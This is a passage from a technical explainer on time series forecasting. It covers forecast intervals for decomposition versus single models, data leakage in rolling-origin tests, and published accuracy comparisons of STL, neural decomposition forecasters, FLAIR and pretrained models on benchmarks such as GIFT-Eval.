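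Assuming that trend and seasonal errors are independent would not be a safe default either. SAS's *Forecast Combination Models* warns that intervals for a weighted average of rival forecasts may be too narrow if they assume independent errors and the errors are positively correlated. Rival forecasts usually miss in the same direction because, as a reply in the forum thread *Do we need to check residual diagnostics for time series forecast combinations* puts it, "they are forecasts of the same thing." Trend and seasonal errors, by contrast, come from splitting one series, so they often offset each other, and assuming independence can then make the interval too wide.

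The residuals cause a separate problem. Suppose the seasonal effect is fixed, the trend is known and the forecaster averages n years of detrended values whose noise variance is $s^2$. The adjusted series then has a noise variance of

$$s^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

because the average contains each year's own noise. The next year's noise is not in the average, so the forecast error has a variance of

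$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With three years of data, the error variance is twice what the adjusted series implies, so the interval is about 30 percent too narrow. With ten years, the interval is about 10 percent too narrow.

### Intervals from a single model

A single model avoids the residual problem because its errors are measured on the observed series, so each past error includes the error in the model's seasonal estimate at the time. For additive Holt-Winters, SAS modifies the variance formula for Holt's method. Holt's formula gives a shock j periods before the target date a weight of $\alpha + j\alpha\gamma$, and the Holt-Winters version adds $\delta(1-\alpha)$ to that weight whenever j is a multiple of m. In the company's case, the weight at j = 4 is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is why an error of 4 raised the forecast for a year later by 3.6. The table gives the standard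 deviation of the forecast error, with the same weights, as a multiple of the one-step standard deviation.

| Quarters ahead | Season frozen | Season updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 2.17 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 2.43 | 2.59 |

The two columns are equal for the first year because a change in the first-quarter effect can't affect a forecast until the next first quarter. After that, changes in the seasonal pattern widen the interval by 3 to 7 percent in this example.

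On US auto sales, Nau found that Winters' multiplicative method had the same RMSE as Holt's method on seasonally adjusted data, but its forecast intervals widened faster. He attributes the faster widening to the method's allowance for a changing seasonal pattern. His fitted weights were 0.45 for the level, 0.02 for the trend and 0.24 for the season. In the additive formula, a seasonal weight of that size adds only about 2 percent to the interval width 13 months ahead, so the trend weight or the multiplicative form probably accounts for some of the widening. Nau also warns that Winters' intervals are sometimes extremely wide.

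The Holt-Winters formula takes the current seasonal estimates as exact and includes only the error from future changes. A structural model also includes the uncertainty in the current estimates. In the January example, that uncertainty accounts for 25.8 of the seasonal error variance of 34.8, and next year's drift accounts for the other 9. The Kalman filter calculates both parts, along with the covariance between the trend and seasonal errors at each horizon.

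These formulas all assume the model is correct, and they usually treat the fitted weights or variances as known. A forecaster can check any of the intervals by making forecasts from past dates, redoing the decomposition or refitting the model each time, and counting how often the outcome fell inside the interval. The spread of the forecast errors at each horizon can also replace the formula. This spread includes the seasonal error and the covariance without separate estimates of either, but measuring it requires a long history. Ten years of monthly data, with the first five reserved for fitting, leave only five Januaries to check.

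## What accuracy comparisons have found

A decomposition forecast and a single-model forecast agree when both come from the same joint model. Most forecasters depart from that model, and only tests on real series can show whether doing so improves accuracy. These tests need care because a decomposition can easily use data from after the forecast origin.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the tester picks a past date as the origin, forecasts using only the data up to then, and records the error at each horizon. The tester then moves the origin forward one period and repeats this. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin test. It uses many origins because a single one can mislead, as it might have in Fritz and Xander's comparison of hotel forecasts, which covered only 1980.

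The tester must also redo the decomposition at every origin, because decomposing the whole series once and then splitting the result into training and test parts lets the test data influence the forecast. Suppose the company holds back its latest year as a test, and an unforeseeable one-off order raises first-quarter sales in that year by 8. An otherwise perfect forecast would be off by 8. But if the company ran X-11 on all its data, including the test year, and the outlier correction didn't catch the order, about 3.3 of it would enter the seasonal estimate and the error would shrink to 4.7. The squared error would fall by nearly two-thirds, although the method had not improved.

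The trend estimate can also use future data. A centered 2×4 average for the last training quarter gives weights of 1/4 and 1/8 to the next two quarters. If a permanent contract worth 8 a quarter starts in the first test quarter, it raises the trend estimate for the last training quarter by 3. Statisticians call both problems data leakage, meaning that the test uses information the forecaster would not have had.

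Scoring a forecast against seasonally adjusted data also makes it look more accurate than it is. The adjusted series contains no seasonal effects, so the score leaves out most of the error in the seasonal forecast. A fair test adds the seasonal forecast back and compares the total with the observed figure.

### Nineteen US economic series

Bell and Sotiris came closest to a fair test of this question in 2010. They used 19 monthly US series, including housing starts, retail sales, exports, consumer prices, the unemployment rate and the money supply. At each forecast origin, they reran the seasonal adjustment on the data up to that date and forecast the next 24 months. For housing starts, the origin moved a month at a time from January 1986 to December 2006, giving 252 sets of forecasts. Forecasts 24 months ahead from neighboring origins share 23 of their 24 months, so the 252 errors at that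 horizon cover only about 11 separate two-year periods.

They forecast the adjusted series with six simple models. One was simple exponential smoothing, which has no slope, and two had a constant slope. The other three were versions of a model whose slope can change, with different settings for how fast it changes.

How the models handled the slope affected accuracy most. The no-slope model was best for five series, including housing starts and the unemployment rate, and a constant slope was best for seven, including exports and total retail sales. A changing slope was best for consumer credit and the money supply. For employment and both versions of manufacturers' inventories, a changing slope was best at short horizons, but a constant slope or no slope was better at long ones. This fits the earlier finding that forecasts that extend the latest slope tend to overshoot.

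Three choices about the seasonal adjustment itself made much less difference:

| Choice | Series with no appreciable difference in RMSE |
|---|---|
| X-11 or model-based adjustment | 17 of 19 |
| Forecasting from the adjusted series or the trend estimates | 16 of 19 |
| Revised or unrevised past estimates | 15 of 19 |

The last row relates to the problem that past adjusted values contain information from later months. To avoid this, Bell and Sotiris built a second series from the first estimate for each month, as an agency would have published it at the time. This rarely changed forecast accuracy, so the problem is probably minor for large economic aggregates. When one of the three choices did affect accuracy, the difference could be large. For retail inventories 24 months ahead, forecasts from the trend estimates had an RMSE of about 7 percent, compared with 4 percent for forecasts from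 the adjusted series.

They then compared the decomposition forecasts with those of a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to the unadjusted data. They excluded employment because of a program error, which left 18 series. The decomposition forecasts were possibly more accurate for 13 series, neither method was clearly better for 3, and the decomposition forecasts were possibly less accurate for 2. One of those 2 was manufacturers' shipments, for which the ARIMA model did better only for forecasts more than 12 months ahead.

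Bell and Sotiris wrote "possibly" because they had no tests of statistical significance. If the methods were equally good and the series were independent, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But the series are not independent, because they describe the same economy over overlapping years, and six of the 19 are older and newer versions of three series.

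The design also favored decomposition in one respect. Most of the later comparisons used whichever of the six trend models turned out best for each series, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. The best of six forecasts usually looks better than a single forecast even when the methods are equally good, and decomposition was compared with only one seasonal ARIMA model per series. However, the form of that ARIMA model was chosen using the full series, including the test years, which may have helped it a little.

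They also estimated calendar effects and outliers on the full series and removed them before the test began. Both methods received the same cleaned data, so this does not clearly favor either, but the test can't show how the methods cope with a strike or a sudden change in level.

The trend model is the most likely reason for decomposition's 13 wins. Each seasonal ARIMA model used two differences, so the slope of its forecasts could change over time. For building permits, one of the series on which decomposition won, the best trend model had no slope. A single seasonal model with a fixed or zero slope might have done just as well, but the study did not include one.

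### Two older tests of STL

Theodosiou (2011), in *Forecasting monthly and quarterly time series using STL decomposition*, tested a method that splits a series with STL, extrapolates combinations of the parts and adds the results. On series from two forecasting competitions, M1 and NN3, it did well against ARIMA, Theta, Holt-Winters and Holt's damped trend, especially at long horizons. These results supported decomposition over the standard statistical methods of the time, but the method was new and its inventor ran the test.

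A decade later, *STL Decomposition of Time Series Can Benefit Forecasting Done by Statistical Methods* (Ouyang, Ravier and Jabloun, 2021) added STL to existing forecasting methods. The study took 332 monthly industry series from the M3 competition, gave each method 84 months of history and forecast up to 24 months ahead from a single origin. Its score averages two error measures, each relative to a benchmark that repeats the last seasonally adjusted value. A score below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark. In the table, ETS is a family of exponential smoothing models that includes Holt-Winters.

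| Method | 1 month ahead | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.002 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| ARIMA | 0.701 | 0.802 | 0.910 |
| STL, then ARIMA | 0.674 | 0.792 | 0.887 |
| ETS | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.892 |
| STL, then ETS | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.882 |
| Theta | 0.710 | 0.794 | 0.866 |
| STL, then Theta | 0.649 | 0.747 | 0.836 |

By their calculation, STL improved the average score by 1.5 percent for ARIMA, 0.9 percent for ETS and 5 percent for Theta. Theta already removes seasonality with a classical decomposition, so its gain came from replacing one decomposition with another and is little evidence for splitting a series. Only the ARIMA and ETS results compare a decomposition forecast with a single model, and those gains are small. Two years ahead, the plain ETS forecasts were no better than the seasonal naive forecast, and STL improved them by only about 1 percent.

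STL made five machine learning methods less accurate, by between 1.1 percent (decision tree) and 3.3 percent (random forest). The detailed results imply a larger loss of accuracy for one of the five, k-nearest neighbors, which forecasts by averaging the outcomes that followed similar stretches of the past. Its error score rose from 1.096 to 1.228 one month ahead, and by about 8 percent on average over the five forecast horizons.

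Ouyang and colleagues also made no comparison with the raw data. Before training, they removed seasonality from every series that tested as seasonal, using either a classical multiplicative decomposition or STL. The study therefore shows that STL was a worse preparation than the classical method for these five learners, not that they did better without decomposition. The researchers used only basic versions of each method and drew the training examples from one short series at a time, whereas current neural forecasters learn from far more data.

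### Which part neural forecasters get wrong

Many recent neural forecasters decompose the input with a moving average, forecast the smooth part and the remainder separately, and add the two forecasts. The moving average uses only data from before the forecast origin, so this design does not leak future data.

Han, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Loss Framework for Decomposition-based Time Series Forecasting Methods*, measured the errors in the trend and seasonal parts separately. They trained three decomposition-based networks on four sets of electricity transformer readings, two hourly and two at 15-minute intervals, and forecast 96 to 720 steps ahead. The table shows the mean squared error of the trend part divided by that of the seasonal part.

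| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| ETTm1 (15-minute) | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| ETTm2 (15-minute) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

On three of the four datasets, the squared error of the trend forecast was roughly 2 to 5 times that of the seasonal forecast. On the fourth, it was about half as large. The gap is smaller in RMSE, where a ratio of 5 becomes about 2.2. For each dataset, the same part was harder for all three networks, so which part is harder depends mostly on the data.

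The result is useful in deciding where to put effort, but the study's design limits it in two ways. The "seasonal" part is everything left after subtracting the moving average, so it includes irregular noise that no method can forecast. The horizons are also long compared with the cycle. On hourly data with a daily pattern, 96 to 720 steps is 4 to 30 cycles, which gives a trend error time to grow. A monthly forecast for next year covers one cycle, so the seasonal error may matter more there.

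Han and colleagues changed the training to focus the networks on whichever part had the larger error, but this reduced the overall squared error on these four datasets by only 1.1 percent at most.

Panta, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting*. They split the input with a moving average, then sent the trend through a small network and the remainder through one of four existing forecasters. Across the four forecasters, the average squared error fell by 9.46 percent on weather, electricity and transformer data.

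Many neural forecasters normalize each input window (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation) and reverse this at the end. Besides adding decomposition, Panta and colleagues kept this step for the trend but removed it for the seasonal part. DLinear had the largest gain of the four models, at 15.82 percent. It already splits its input with a moving average, so its gain can't come from adding a decomposition. The change in normalization or the new trend network probably accounts for much of it.

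The benefit also varied with the data. On gauge heights from a Louisiana river, the new design raised PatchTST's squared error at three of four horizons. As Bell and Sotiris also found, how the series was split often mattered little. A mixture of several moving averages did about as well as a single one. A frequency-based split gave similar errors on the weather data but did badly on one transformer dataset, where its squared error at the longest horizon was 1.120, compared with 0.429 for the moving average.

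### A multiplicative split against STL

In May 2026 a developer published FLAIR, a much simpler method that separates level and season by multiplication (Honda, 2026, *Don't Learn the Shape*). It forecasts the total for each cycle and divides that total among the seasons in fixed shares, using each season's average share over the last two cycles.

The company's first-quarter sales were 26.6 percent of the annual total two years ago and 26.5 percent last year. The decomposition forecasts for next year's quarters are 132, 120, 114 and 134, which add up to 500. If FLAIR forecast the same total, its quarterly forecasts would be 132.8, 119.5, 112.8 and 135.0. The two sets of forecasts differ by about 1 in each quarter because the company's seasonal effects are fixed amounts, and FLAIR scales them up as sales grow.

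Honda tested the method on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets, at frequencies from seconds to years. The score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the method's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error. A score of 0.8 means the method's error is 20 percent lower on average.

| Forecaster | Kind | Error relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
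| Timer-S1 | Pretrained | 0.69 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.705 |
| FLAIR | Multiplicative split | 0.838 |
| PatchTST | Neural, trained on each dataset | 0.849 |
| Seasonal naive | Benchmark | 1.000 |
| ETS | Single statistical model | 1.067 |
| ARIMA | Single statistical model | 1.074 |
| Theta | Classical decomposition and smoothing | 1.090 |
| STL with ridge regression | Additive split | 1.464 |

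The last row shows a decomposition forecast. It removes the seasonal component with STL and forecasts the rest with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Its error was 46 percent higher than the error from repeating the last cycle. This figure covers 94 of the 97 tasks because the other three did not meet the STL software's length requirement.

Honda blames the additive split, since subtracting a fixed seasonal amount works poorly when the seasonal swings change with the level, but the test does not isolate this cause. The STL version also used a Box-Cox transformation. That family includes the logarithm, and an additive split of logarithms is a multiplicative split of the original data. The regression's task also differed, because FLAIR forecasts one total per cycle, so 14 daily totals cover 336 hours, while STL leaves an adjusted value to forecast for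 every hour. The STL settings were untuned and close to the software's defaults, and Honda concedes that tuning might narrow the gap. The result is evidence against running STL with default settings on thousands of mixed series, but it does not overturn the results on monthly economic data.

These results may also understate the accuracy of the statistical models. On another benchmark, with 25 datasets, ARIMA scored 0.865 and TBATS, a smoothing model for complicated seasonal patterns, scored 0.744. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model from an earlier generation than those at the top of the table, scored 0.791.

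Honda's tests of the seasonal shares are more useful for a decomposition forecaster. None of eight more elaborate ways to estimate the shares, including smoothing and shrinkage, significantly improved on the two-cycle average, and two were significantly worse. One of these, shrinkage toward equal shares, raised the error by 0.5 percent. Changing the number of cycles in the average from one to the whole history moved the overall error by about 1 percent. The error did not change smoothly with the number of cycles (four did worse than both two and five), so differences of this size may mean little. On this benchmark, there was more room to improve the level forecast than the seasonal pattern.

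Using the wrong seasonal period increased the error far more. On one set of hourly series, a period of 23 instead of 24 multiplied the error by almost 8. On monthly hospital data, a period of 11 instead of 12 raised it by 14 percent.

FLAIR was less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on 19 of the 97 tasks. Its worst result was on weekly series with a 52-week cycle, where its error was 2.31 times the benchmark's. The overall scores of PatchTST and FLAIR were statistically indistinguishable, and Honda counts the comparison as a tie.

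### Pretrained models against seasonal baselines

Pretrained forecasting models, also called foundation models, are neural networks that developers train once on a very large collection of series. A user gives the model the history of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting anything. In effect these are single-model forecasts, because the network predicts the observed series, including its seasonal pattern.

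On GIFT-Eval, the best pretrained models in the table above have errors about 30 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast, while the standard statistical models are 7 to 9 percent worse than that baseline. Newer pretrained models do slightly better. *$t_0$* (2026), a September report on one family of them, gives a score of 0.687 for the family's newer version, third among released pretrained models behind TimesFM-3.0 and Granite-PatchTST-FM.

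The leading models differ much less from one another than from the baseline. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compared a new pretrained model with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1 on the 97 tasks. The new model's errors were 0.3 to 2 percent higher than theirs, and all three confidence intervals were consistent with no difference.

Systems that combine several models do better than any one of them. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) ranked the public GIFT-Eval entries on September 14, 2026 by average position across the tasks. The top two were agentic systems, which use AI agents or language models to choose or produce forecasts. Their own entry, which uses a fixed table to assign pretrained models, many of them with extra training, to each task, came third of 130. The best of the six models in its pool came 23rd on its own. Ranks can exaggerate the differences, since many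 entries have almost the same error.

An average score also doesn't show how a model handles a particular pattern. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took real series, strengthened one feature at a time and checked whether the forecasts of seven pretrained models changed by the right amount. The features included the slope of the trend and how much the size of the seasonal swings varied from year to year or day to day. A model scores 0 if its forecasts change by exactly the right amount and 1 if it ignores the change. On the short-horizon GIFT-Eval tasks, the average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the forecasts reflected only part of the change.

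When the researchers steepened the trend, a simple straight-line forecast responded more accurately than any of the pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may damp a strong trend. Damping is a fault in this test because the steeper trend is made to continue into the test period, but Gardner and McKenzie found that it often lowers the error on real series. When the researchers trained Chronos-2 further on the response score alone, its response error fell by 21 percent, but its ordinary forecast error rose by 12 percent.

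Scores for a specific feature were only slightly better than general scores for choosing a model. Among real series with changing seasonal swings, the three models with the best general scores included the most accurate one in 42 of 58 cases. The three models with the best scores for response to changing seasonality included it in 45.

Data leakage can affect tests of pretrained models, because their training data may have included the test series or copies of them. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Meyer and colleagues, in which only 6 percent of 401 datasets used with 22 published models had never appeared in any model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect, since a model trained on other series covering 2020 has information about the pandemic that no forecaster had in January of that year. Hyndman, a statistician and co-author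 of the OTexts textbook, also thinks many papers compare new models with badly implemented statistical ones.

Direct leakage is unlikely to explain the whole 30 percent gap. The first version of the *$t_0$* model learned only from synthetic series and from training data that GIFT-Eval keeps separate from its tests, and it still scored 0.724. Another benchmark, TIME, uses datasets that its makers chose from outside public training collections. Two older models whose developers admit to test-data leakage scored worse than the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval, so leakage did not guarantee a good score.

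These benchmark results don't settle which method a forecaster with a few monthly or quarterly series should choose. GIFT-Eval mixes many frequencies and subjects, and its only result here for an STL forecast is for the untuned version. Hyndman recommends using rolling-origin tests on one's own data to compare methods with properly set up statistical models, and considering the cost of running each method as well as its error.
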